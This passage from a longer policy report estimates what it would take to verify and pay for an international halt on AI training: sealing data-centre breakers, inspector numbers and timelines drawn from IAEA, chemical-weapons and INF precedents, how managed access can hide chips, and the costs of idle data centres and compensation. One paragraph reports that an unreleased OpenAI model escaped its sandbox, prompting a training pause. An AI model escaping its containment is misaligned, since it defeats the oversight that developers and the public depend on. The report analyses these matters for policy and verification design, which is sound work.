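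Seals add little to the cost. A site with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers has about 3,100 racks, or 156 rows of 20. Sealing each row's breaker at 300 sites would take 47,000 seals, and checking them monthly would mean 560,000 checks a year. The IAEA verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. Inspectors had to cut off its traditional metal seal and take it back to headquarters, but they can check its newer model on site by comparing photographs. If each check took two minutes, 11 full-time people could do all 560,000, not counting travel.

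Other inspectorates work at very different intensities. Their figures, in round numbers, are:

| Inspectorate | Staff | What they cover | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 870, about 275 of them in the field | 1,300 nuclear sites | €171 million |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 500 | About 240 visits a year to chemical companies | €80 million |
| US meat and poultry inspection | 8,000 | 6,800 plants | A little over $1 billion |
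| US resident nuclear inspectors | Just over 100 | Fifty-odd power stations | Part of a larger budget |

US meat inspection comes closest to the 6,000-person estimate in both size and cost. American law requires a federal inspector to be present when a plant slaughters animals for sale, and plants that only process meat are visited at least once a shift. One government has paid for this for decades, so scale alone is no obstacle. But the inspectors are citizens working under their own country's law, and a plant that turned them away could not sell its meat. A data centre whose chips are off would not lose anything comparable by refusing inspection.

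It could be cheaper to copy the arrangement for resident nuclear inspectors, who come and go freely and mostly work ordinary hours. Posting two at each of 300 data centres would take 600 people, all close enough to respond quickly to an alarm. The US regulator moves its resident inspectors to other sites after some years so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff, and a treaty inspectorate would need the same rule.

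The chemical weapons inspectorate also kept inspectors at destruction plants for as long as the plants were running, until member states finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. It could reassign those inspectors as each plant finished its work. A halt has no shrinking stockpile, so it would need as many inspectors in its fifth year as in its first.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects to arms-control comparisons of this kind. It calls treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose technology and the rivalry is over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. The objection does not change the number or cost of inspectors needed to guard a building, and the IAEA also inspects a civil industry. It matters more for whether data-centre operators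 would accept inspectors. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes IAEA rules that forbid inspectors' tests from hampering or delaying a plant's normal operation. Electricity companies accept inspectors partly because their reactors keep running, whereas inspectors enforcing a full shutdown would be there to make sure the data centre does not operate at all.

### How quickly inspections could begin

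The best precedent for speed is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. They signed it on 8 December 1987, it took effect on 1 June 1988, and the first inspectors arrived on 1 July. The inspectors had 60 days to check the declared sites, so the first round was over less than nine months after the signing. American teams visited more than 100 sites and Soviet teams about 30. The United States had set up a new agency for the work in January 1988, staffed it largely from the armed forces, and rehearsed at American bases.

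From July 1988 each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They stayed for 13 years. That limit is higher than the 20 people per data centre in the estimate above, so four permanent posts at a large site do not seem excessive.

A first count of AI chips could fit into the same 60 days. To identify 3,000 randomly chosen chips at a site with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers, inspectors would have to open about 2,670 servers. If two people need ten minutes to open each server and read the chip's number, ten pairs would need just under six working days. With four more people to search the building, a team of 24 could finish a site in ten days, including travel, and six sites in 60 days. Fifty teams, or 1,200 people, could cover 300 sites. Sealing the main breakers would be much quicker and need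 not wait for the count. Fifty teams each sealing one site a day could shut down all 300 in a week, plus travel time.

A sudden AI halt would share some of the conditions that made the INF timetable possible. Two governments would matter far more than the rest, and the largest sites are fixed, conspicuous and mostly known. There are also few companies, and Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could concentrate on five to ten of them. He adds that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. A full shutdown would also be as simple as the INF ban, because a single running AI chip would prove a violation, just as a single missile of the forbidden class would have after the INF's final deadline.

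Data-centre inspections would take longer to start because they lack the groundwork and expertise that the INF Treaty's inspections had. The INF talks began in 1981, and by the signing the two sides had agreed in detail where inspectors could go, which instruments they could bring and what they could measure. Both armies already employed people who knew missiles. No government has a corps of data-centre inspectors, and there is no agreed manual for counting chips. The gate guards could learn their work fairly quickly, but if a course took three months and training centres could take 1,000 people at a time, the last of 6,000 would start work 18 months after the first course began.

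Most AI chips belong to companies, whereas most of the missiles belonged to governments. In the United States, inspectors generally need the owner's consent or a warrant to search private business premises. Arranging access can take years, as it did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in April 1997, more than four years after governments began to sign it, but Congress did not pass the law that opened American chemical companies to its inspectors until October 1998. The first inspections of those companies took place in 2000. Without similar legislation, inspectors under an AI treaty could have a right of entry under international law and still be kept out of American data centres.

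Even a clear legal right does not guarantee entry. The IAEA can demand access to some places within 24 hours, sometimes within two hours, and it used this power 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. But in February 2026 the agency stopped all its field verification in Iran because of the conflict there, according to the Director General's June statement to its board (IAEA, 2026). Seals and cameras could keep recording during such a stoppage, but nobody could come to read them or investigate an alarm.

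If the United States and China inspected each other directly, as the INF parties did, they would also need very different numbers of inspectors. If sites were distributed like computing power, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China, 216 of the 300 would be American and 30 Chinese. At 20 people a site, China would need 4,320 inspectors living in the United States, and the United States would need 600 in China. American counter-intelligence officers would probably object to that many. An international agency could recruit inspectors from other countries, but it would take longer to set up, and neither government could be sure whom the inspectors really worked for.

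Belfield expects progress to be gradual. In his plan for an international AI agency, trial inspections of data centres come in the fifth and last phase, after years of joint testing and standard-setting. He notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build. A sudden halt would have to start with that last phase. Governments could shorten the delay by preparing now. The IAEA, for example, maintains "enhanced readiness" to return to North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2009. A reserve of 1,200 people for the first count would cost $300 million a year if they were employed full-time, and much less if they were soldiers, engineers and customs officers who trained together for a few weeks a year.

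With such a reserve, an agreed manual and the necessary laws already in place, inspectors could seal the largest sites within weeks of signing, and a first count within nine months looks achievable. Without these preparations, the count would more plausibly take a year or two, mainly because of the time needed to pass the laws and hire inspectors.

### What inspectors could learn, and what the host may hide

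Inspectors who learn enough to confirm a halt also learn things the host would rather keep secret. Harack and colleagues consider this trade-off between transparency and security the central political problem for some AI agreements. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own draft agreement.

In a working data centre, inspectors could see how many chips of each type a company has and how it connects and cools them. Labels and work orders might identify customers, including armed forces and intelligence agencies. Network traffic could show the size of a model and how its developer divides training among chips. An inspector could also plant a listening device or note where a saboteur would do the most damage.

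The usual compromise is managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's stronger inspection agreements both allow. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, switch off screens, choose the route and escort the visitors, but has to find another way to answer the inspectors' question. In a data centre, the host could hide the network switches behind panels and turn the rack labels round, but leave the chips' serial numbers visible. Inspectors could leave their phones at the gate and use cameras that both sides had examined beforehand.

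The older nuclear rules protect the host further. According to Nuclear Policy 101, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, keep inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards allow, and send only inspectors whom the inspected state has approved. Each rule is reasonable, but a hostile government could use its right of approval to reject competent inspectors.

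Some of these limits make inspections much less likely to detect missing chips. Suppose that inspectors pick 300 chips at random out of 100,000, and that the host may withhold 5% of the sample, or 15 chips, on the grounds that certain servers are secret. If 1,000 chips are missing, the sample will include about three of them, and the host can withhold all three. Inspectors would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if the host had no right to refuse. With that right, they are certain to find one only if the sample includes more than 15 missing chips. For a 95% chance of that, about 7,600 chips would have to be missing, nearly eight times as many.

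Closed rooms create a similar gap. If 5% of the site is off limits, the sample covers only the other 95%, and 5,000 H100s running in the closed part could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only six days. Under a full shutdown, readings from a closed room's power cable and cooling pipes would show that nothing is running there, but not whether the declared chips are inside. A neutral inspector from a country that both sides accept might be allowed to count them and report only the number.

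### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*, War on the Rocks). Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared, rather than an engineer's calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

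Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks AI could make this old problem worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. The monitors would learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national-security work. Even sparse reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments if combined with satellite images, hiring records and electricity data. The host would also have to worry about what a rival's future AI might find in data stored today.

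Daley argues that this creates a feedback loop. A host that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology speeds up the loop, because the same analysis that detects a forbidden run also extracts more secrets. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make an agreement harder to reach.

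He proposes to slow the loop by designing monitoring channels that transmit only whether the host is complying and let the host check what was sent. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody has shown it can work for AI computing against a hostile state. He also wants joint tests before governments commit to positions. A group of scientific experts did this for nuclear testing, but took two decades.

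The argument is plausible, but it rests on history and reasoning rather than on any trial, and some of the history is evidence against it. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with giving negotiators more options near the end of the Cold War, which eventually made the INF Treaty possible. However, those missiles were about to be scrapped, so whatever inspectors learned about them soon lost its value. What inspectors learned about halted chips would stay valuable, because the chips' owners hope to use them again.

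Daley's example concerns running chips, and inspectors learn much less from counting chips that are switched off. An AI chip's working memory empties when it loses power, so a switched-off rack contains no model or customer data, and the host can lock the disks that store them in another room. There is also no traffic to record or pattern of experiments to reconstruct. Inspectors get most of their information from the first count. If nothing moves afterwards, they learn from each later visit only that the seals are intact, whereas live monitoring yields new information every day.

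The count would still be sensitive, more so for China than for the United States. Analysts already publish fairly good estimates of how many chips the big American companies own. A full Chinese declaration would reveal how many chips Huawei has made and how many were smuggled in, and Washington could then judge how well its export controls work. Both sides would also be giving each other a list of potential targets, with floor plans showing the power supply at each site.

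Switching chips off also does not help with undeclared sites, where the dispute of 1963 could return almost unchanged. Suppose that American intelligence lists 50 suspicious buildings in China, one of which hides a data centre. If inspectors choose at random, three visits a year have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. Neither would reassure Washington much, and for Beijing each extra visit could mean foreign officers inside another military base. If satellites and informants cut the list to ten buildings, the chances rise to 30% and 70%, so the difference between three and seven visits matters far more when the intelligence is good.

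## What idle data centres cost

Inspectors at 300 halted data centres might cost $1.5 billion to $4.3 billion a year. The idle data centres would cost far more, because their owners would have to keep paying for buildings and chips that earn nothing. Anyone estimating that cost could easily count the same money twice, once as the owner's loss and again as a loss to lenders or customers.

### Whose loss it is

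The owner of an idle data centre loses the revenue the site would have earned, minus the running costs avoided, which are mainly electricity. The research firm Bernstein estimates that a year's electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs $1.3 billion, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to a Chinese article by 卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein treats wages as negligible.

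Lenders lose money when a data centre's owner cannot repay its debts, and shareholders lose money when its share price falls. These losses are part of the owner's loss, so adding them to it would count the same money twice. If a halt costs a company $10 billion and it goes bankrupt with $6 billion of unpaid loans, its lenders lose $6 billion and its shareholders lose $4 billion, for a total of $10 billion.

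When a data centre is idle, society loses the services its chips would have provided, which are worth at least what customers would have paid for them. But it saves the electricity and other resources the chips would have used. The net cost excludes the money already spent on the chips, because that money is gone whether they run or not.

Depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of equipment that accountants record as a cost, is the easiest item to count twice. Suppose a site earns $12 billion a year, spends $1.3 billion on electricity and has $8.9 billion of depreciation and interest. It makes a profit of $1.8 billion in a year when it runs and a loss of $8.9 billion in a year when it is off, so a year's halt costs the owner $10.7 billion, which equals the lost revenue minus the saved electricity. Adding the $8.9 billion again would give $19.6 billion, nearly twice the true figure. Rent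 can also be counted twice, because an AI developer pays for its rented chips out of its sales, so an estimate should not include both the developer's lost sales and the landlord's lost rent.

Few owners publish the revenue of a single site, but depreciation and interest are easier to estimate. Together they equal what an owner loses by idling a site that would only just have broken even. The loss is larger at a more profitable site and smaller at one that would not have covered these fixed costs.

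### The fixed cost of one site

Take a site with $40 billion of capital, 60% of it in equipment that lasts five years and 40% in buildings and power supply that last twenty. With interest at 5%, the cost is:

yearly fixed cost = equipment ÷ its lifetime + buildings ÷ their lifetime + interest rate × capital

24 ÷ 5 + 16 ÷ 20 + 0.05 × 40 = 4.8 + 0.8 + 2.0 = $7.6 billion

That is about $21 million a day. The figure includes interest on the full $40 billion, so it applies to the first year. An owner who repaid the capital in equal yearly instalments over the same lifetimes would pay $6.8 billion a year.

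Published estimates of the cost of building a data centre range from $34.6 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave $50 billion in a speech reported in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. According to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026), Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion in June 2026, then lowered this in October to between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the make of chip, after revising its assumptions about memory and storage.

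The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the servers, while Bernstein counts the whole site's power and assumes that the racks take 78% of it. On that assumption, Epoch AI's price falls to about $34 billion per gigawatt of site power. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle cost $35 billion and drew 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026, which is $32 billion per gigawatt.

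The lifetime of the chips matters at least as much as the price. With Epoch AI's figures, twenty-year buildings and 5% interest, the fixed cost per gigawatt of server power is:

| Lifetime of the equipment | Fixed cost per year | Fixed cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.9 billion | $35 million |
| 4 years | $10.4 billion | $28 million |
| 5 years | $8.9 billion | $24 million |
| 6 years | $7.9 billion | $22 million |
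| 8 years | $6.7 billion | $18 million |

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes a lifespan of three years, because data-centre chips often last no longer than that. Bernstein puts the lifespan of servers and network equipment at four to six years.

These lifetimes describe chips in use, and a chip that is off hardly wears out. If wear alone decided when owners replaced their chips, a year in storage would postpone the replacement by a year. The owner would lose only the interest and the buildings' depreciation, which come to $2.9 billion instead of $8.9 billion.

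Chips lose their value mostly because better ones come on the market. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that Nvidia's new Rubin system earns 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best version of the previous system, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. Where electricity is scarce, an owner therefore has good reason to replace older chips while they still work. After two years under seal, a chip could be in perfect condition but have few potential buyers.

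This loss would probably be smaller in a worldwide halt than in a pause by one company, because the newer chips would be off too. If the agreement also stopped factories from making more, the stored chips would face less competition when they returned to use. The table's figures are therefore close to an upper limit on the loss from ageing.

Lost profit could exceed this figure. Huang says that a one-gigawatt site can earn $40 billion a year, so a year's closure would cost $38.7 billion after the saving on electricity. But he sells the equipment, which gives him a reason to quote a high number. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a gigawatt costs $10.2 billion a year to provide, including electricity, that ratio implies annual sales of about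 $21 billion, roughly half of Huang's figure. Few AI companies are growing as fast as Anthropic, so most sites surely earn less.

### From one site to the industry

AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide. As an illustration, 40 gigawatts at $35 billion each would require $1.4 trillion of capital. Using the ratio of fixed cost to capital in the table's five-year row, the fixed cost would be about $280 billion a year, or $770 million a day. It would be $210 billion a year for 30 gigawatts and $350 billion for 50. The highest estimate for the cost of inspectors would add less than 2% to the $280 billion.

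The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Each additional $1 trillion of finished data centres would add about $200 billion a year to the cost of keeping them idle, so a halt gets more expensive the longer governments wait. A halt that also stopped construction would save whatever part of the $6 trillion companies had not yet committed.

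Sales are another measure of the cost. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take in $67 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI expected $36 billion for the whole of 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın gelir beklentisinde 20 milyar dolarlık düşüş* attributes a $20 billion gap between estimates of OpenAI's revenue to this difference in method.

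Together the two companies sell roughly $100 billion of AI services a year, and a full shutdown would stop nearly all of those sales. It would also stop chips that do less visible work, such as choosing which advertisements and videos people see. Companies report the revenue from that work as advertising, so a count of AI sales would leave it out.

The two main parties, the United States and China, would bear very unequal shares of the cost. If idle costs are proportional to computing power, the United States, with 72% of the capacity added since 2022, would bear about $200 billion of the $280 billion, and China, with 10%, about $28 billion. China's share may be even lower, because ChinaTalk estimates Chinese construction costs at about $6 million per megawatt, less than half of Epoch AI's figure of $14 million per megawatt for everything except the hardware.

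### What a training-only halt would save

How much a training-only halt would save depends on how much computing goes to serving users. Anthropic's share prospectus gives the best public evidence. Tom's Hardware worked out this division of its $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
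| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |

The last row includes both training and Anthropic staff's use of Claude for their work. A halt agreement would have to define which of these uses it forbids.

Anthropic is also not typical of the industry, because frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power. Gartner (2025) forecast that inference would account for 55% of spending on rented AI infrastructure in 2026. That market is worth $37.5 billion, a small part of the total, but it includes many companies that never train a large model.

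Applying these shares to the illustrative $280 billion gives:

| Capacity that inference keeps in use | Idle cost in a training-only halt | Saving compared with a full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 34%, as at Anthropic | $185 billion a year | $95 billion a year |
| 55%, as in Gartner's forecast | $126 billion a year | $154 billion a year |
| 100%, if the freed chips all find customers | None | $280 billion a year |

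The last column shows what reliable monitoring would be worth to owners. If monitors could show that running chips were doing only inference, owners would save between $8 billion and $23 billion for each month sooner that monitoring began. Users would also benefit, because they would keep their services.

Companies might quickly find customers for the chips freed from training. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand for its models exceeds the computing power it has, and it uses the same pool of chips to train models and serve customers. But ending training would roughly triple the capacity it could offer users, and if its competitors also offered their freed capacity, prices would fall sharply. Some chips would probably stay idle because nobody would pay enough to cover their electricity.

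A full shutdown lasting the first half of 2026 would have cost Anthropic $16.3 billion of revenue. It would have saved about $3 billion in marketing and partner fees, but probably little of the computing bill, leaving the company about $13 billion worse off. In a training-only halt, Anthropic would have kept its customers and, at worst, paid for $5.9 billion of computing it could not use.

In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that less training could even help the companies. They think existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business uses, and that developers spend huge sums on small improvements only because their rivals do. They note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. They also admit that relying on inference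 for income may not work, because businesses are moving to cheaper models that anyone can download, and Goldman Sachs has barred employees who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools.

If a halt stopped only training and every existing service continued, current users would lose little, but investors would lose heavily because they paid for shares based on what AI might become. OpenAI projects that its revenue will grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and it is hard to see how the company could achieve that with today's models.

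### Debt, contracts and pensions

The industry increasingly relies on borrowing, so a long closure would be harder to survive than if companies had paid for their data centres out of past profits. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. JP Morgan estimates that borrowed money could pay for up to $7 trillion of AI spending, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* (2025). The same article describes a $27 billion bond that Meta kept off its balance sheet, which makes the debt harder for outsiders to see. Meta accepted an interest rate one percentage point higher than it would otherwise have paid, which adds $270 million a year.

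Smaller cloud companies would fail first. Yields on bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, approached 15% in October, Asianet Newsable reports. Raising the interest rate from 5% to 15% increases the yearly fixed cost of a gigawatt with five-year equipment from $8.9 billion to $13.3 billion. CoreWeave does not pay 15% on its earlier loans, but a company that had to borrow to survive a halt would pay about that rate, if anyone would lend to it at all.

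Long contracts would decide who bears much of the loss. Anthropic planned at least $518 billion of computing over ten years, and about 80% of it was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report relayed in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Other counts go up to about $800 billion, because they include leases and optional purchases. The contracts differ widely in how Anthropic could leave them:

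| Supplier | Amount | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Limited cases, but Nscale bills only for capacity it delivers |

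Lawyers would argue over whether a customer still has to pay for chips that a government has sealed. Google might say that Anthropic owes the minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips, and Anthropic might answer that Google has failed to supply them. Courts could take years to settle the question unless the law implementing the treaty did so.

Anthropic could pay for its five largest computing deals for about two years with no revenue, not counting wages. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and it raised another $91 billion when its shares began trading in November. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver in full. Most of the suppliers' other tenants have far less money.

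A data centre that has contracted to pay for a minimum amount of power would not save the full $1.3 billion per gigawatt by switching off. Without such a contract, the power company may have built lines and generators for a customer that no longer buys power, and would try to recover the cost from its other customers. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. A shutdown would also free tens of gigawatts, which should make power cheaper where lines can carry it to other buyers.

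Chip makers and many of their suppliers would lose new orders. Bernstein estimated in June that a Rubin rack cost $9.1 million, including about $4 million for the AI chips and $3.2 million for memory and storage. Memory makers would therefore suffer nearly as much as Nvidia. People with no direct interest in AI would also lose money, since many pension schemes hold funds that track the whole stock market, and technology companies make up a large part of it.

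Nobody has measured what the services themselves are worth. MacCarthy and Klaus quote a Bank of England report that credits AI with "about 0.1–0.2 percentage points" of annual productivity growth since early 2024. Over two and a half years, that adds up to 0.25 to 0.5 per cent of output, which would be $75 billion to $150 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one.

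A sudden withdrawal would probably cost more than that at first. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, mostly on writing software and office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Some have reorganised their work around AI or no longer employ the people who used to do that work. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would need warning and perhaps exemptions, and inspectors would have to watch the chips that each exemption left running.

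### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Technology shares have recently lost trillions of dollars in value without any halt to AI training. Scripps News' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported that shares in companies tied to AI data centres fell sharply on 5 November. Nvidia lost 9.3%, or about $448 billion, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. The Nasdaq fell another 5.3% on 20 November. By then the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in six weeks, according to an AFP calculation in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*.

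The losses spread well beyond AI developers. Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash* reports that on 20 November the memory maker Micron fell 13.9%, the glass and fibre company Corning 10.9%, and Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment, 15.3%. The S&P 500, which many pension funds follow, closed more than 10% below its October high.

If investors were reacting to the prospect of regulation, the crash would give a rough idea of what they expect restrictions to cost. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, and President Trump blamed the election for the crash. MacCarthy and Klaus disagree, because AI shares were already falling. Nvidia had peaked on 6 October, and CoreWeave lost 17% in the middle of that month. They blame a growing recognition that AI revenue would not justify the investment.

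Share prices are not enough to settle this because too much happened at once. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November, when Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in a day. The shares fell again on the next two days, while investors worried about new tariffs and rising interest rates, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*.

The companies lost $4 trillion of market value in the crash, but their data centres kept running and their customers noticed nothing. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so its fall should not be added to the revenue lost in a halt. In a full shutdown, revenue would stop and borrowers would miss payments. The November figures don't show how banks would cope. The European Central Bank has warned that AI companies' debts are hard to see and that many of the companies own stakes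 in one another or depend on one another's orders, which suggests that one failure could cause several more.

Gartner's estimate helps separate the cost of a halt from losses that would happen anyway. On 14 October Gartner (2026) warned that by the end of 2030 owners might have to write down over $3.5 trillion of their spending on AI infrastructure because their data centres would be worth less than they paid. Owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by then to cover their spending and financing and earn a 12% return. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion, or 42% of that. It also expects more than 80% of the smaller AI cloud companies to close or lose their independence by 2030.

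If Gartner is right, a halt would cost the owners of many data centres less than their fixed costs suggest, because those data centres would never have earned the costs back. But the forecast assumes that companies keep building at their current pace, and it doesn't cover a sudden stop. It is also only one firm's forecast for a fast-growing market, in which Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year.

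### What the companies' own pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, which gives a little evidence from practice. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Part of the pause lasted two weeks. The Associated Press reported that the company announced a broader pause in late September. Anthropic saw no need to pause in mid-August, but at the end of that month it wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

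Neither company appears to have published what its pause cost, but Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit for its own. Anthropic spent about $33 million a day on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so stopping all of it for two weeks would have wasted roughly $460 million. The true figure must be much lower, because the company stopped only part of this work and could use the chips for other things.

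The lasting cost of monitoring may be larger than the cost of the pause. OpenAI's new safety monitoring increases the computing power the company needs by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI uses it to track what the models do, and it would not prove anything to a foreign government. But if treaty monitors imposed a similar burden, owners would still much prefer it to losing all their capacity.

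A company that pauses alone also risks losing customers to its rivals. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. No pause caused the slowdown, but it shows how quickly customers respond to a better product. Under a verified halt, no rival could release a better product, so the companies' own pauses provide little evidence about this part of the cost.

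### Whether the price is worth paying

A halt that cost half a per cent of a year's output would pay for itself if it made a catastrophe that would destroy a year's output half a percentage point less likely. For human extinction, which MIRI's researchers fear, a far smaller reduction in risk would justify the same cost. Anyone who shares their estimate of the danger will think even a full shutdown is worth the cost.

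Opponents can accept this arithmetic and still reject the halt. The halt itself might reduce the risk very little if training could continue in hidden data centres, or if it only postponed the danger by a year. The cost also recurs every year, while the benefit of each further year is harder to predict. Current productivity figures leave out the loss to people who would have gained from new medicines or cheaper services.

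In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a position between the two. They think governments should prepare for severe risks from AI systems that automate AI research, but they are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm. If a slowdown becomes necessary, they want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They require their proposals to have few downsides even if the danger turns out to be small, and not to hold back the use of current systems. A full shutdown meets neither requirement, though a training-only halt comes much closer. They also recommend faster work on verification technology.

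Trump has said he does not want regulations that "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The November crash destroyed that much within weeks, and his government did not fall. The crash may even have made a halt a little easier to accept, since shareholders have already lost some of the profits that a halt would take. It could equally make politicians more anxious to avoid a second shock.

### Who should compensate the owners

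Governments could pay nothing and treat the loss as an ordinary business risk. In the United States, owners would sue under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. They might not win, because in 2002 the Supreme Court decided that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, since it was temporary. A halt with no end date would be harder for the government to defend.

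On the illustrative figures above, governments would need about $280 billion a year to pay all the fixed costs, or $70 billion to pay only the interest so that owners did not default on their loans. Governments could also order lenders and landlords to postpone payments for the length of the halt. This would cost taxpayers nothing at first but would shift the financial strain to banks and bondholders. For a long halt, governments could buy the chips outright. The equipment would cost around $950 billion at its original price, but much less at the price buyers would offer for sealed chips.

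Between 1993 and 2013 the United States bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads for about $17 billion and used it as fuel in power stations. This is a precedent for buying a treaty partner's idle chips, but chips would be a worse purchase because, unlike uranium, they lose their value in a few years.

Compensation based on what owners originally paid would reward bad investments. If Gartner is right about the smaller cloud companies, some would earn more from compensation for an idle data centre than from running it. Payments based on recent earnings would avoid this but would leave out sites that had only just opened. Compensation should also cover only chips that owners held before the talks began, or companies would buy more in order to be paid for switching them off.

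Compensation could strengthen the inspections. If the government paid companies each month only after inspectors had confirmed that the seals were intact and the chip count was correct, a company that secretly moved chips would risk losing the income that kept it solvent. The same incentive would work on a government only if another country were paying it. The United States might have to bear most of the cost of its own idle chips, and it would be very unlikely to pay for China's as well.

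## Letting chips run again under inspection

Owners of halted data centres would save billions of dollars for each month earlier that their chips returned to serving customers. Before restarting a site, its host would have to show that it has declared every computation on its chips, that its declarations are true, and that none of the declared work is forbidden training. Inspectors could not verify this with meters and thermometers, because training and inference look too much alike from outside.

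A host can show the question and the answer to prove that a chip answered a customer's question, but to prove that the chip did nothing else that hour, the host has to account for all of the chip's time. Harack and colleagues list the greater difficulty of proving negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

The quickest way to learn what a company's chips are doing is to question the people who run them and read their records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), an August guest commentary, calls this "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, interview staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything.

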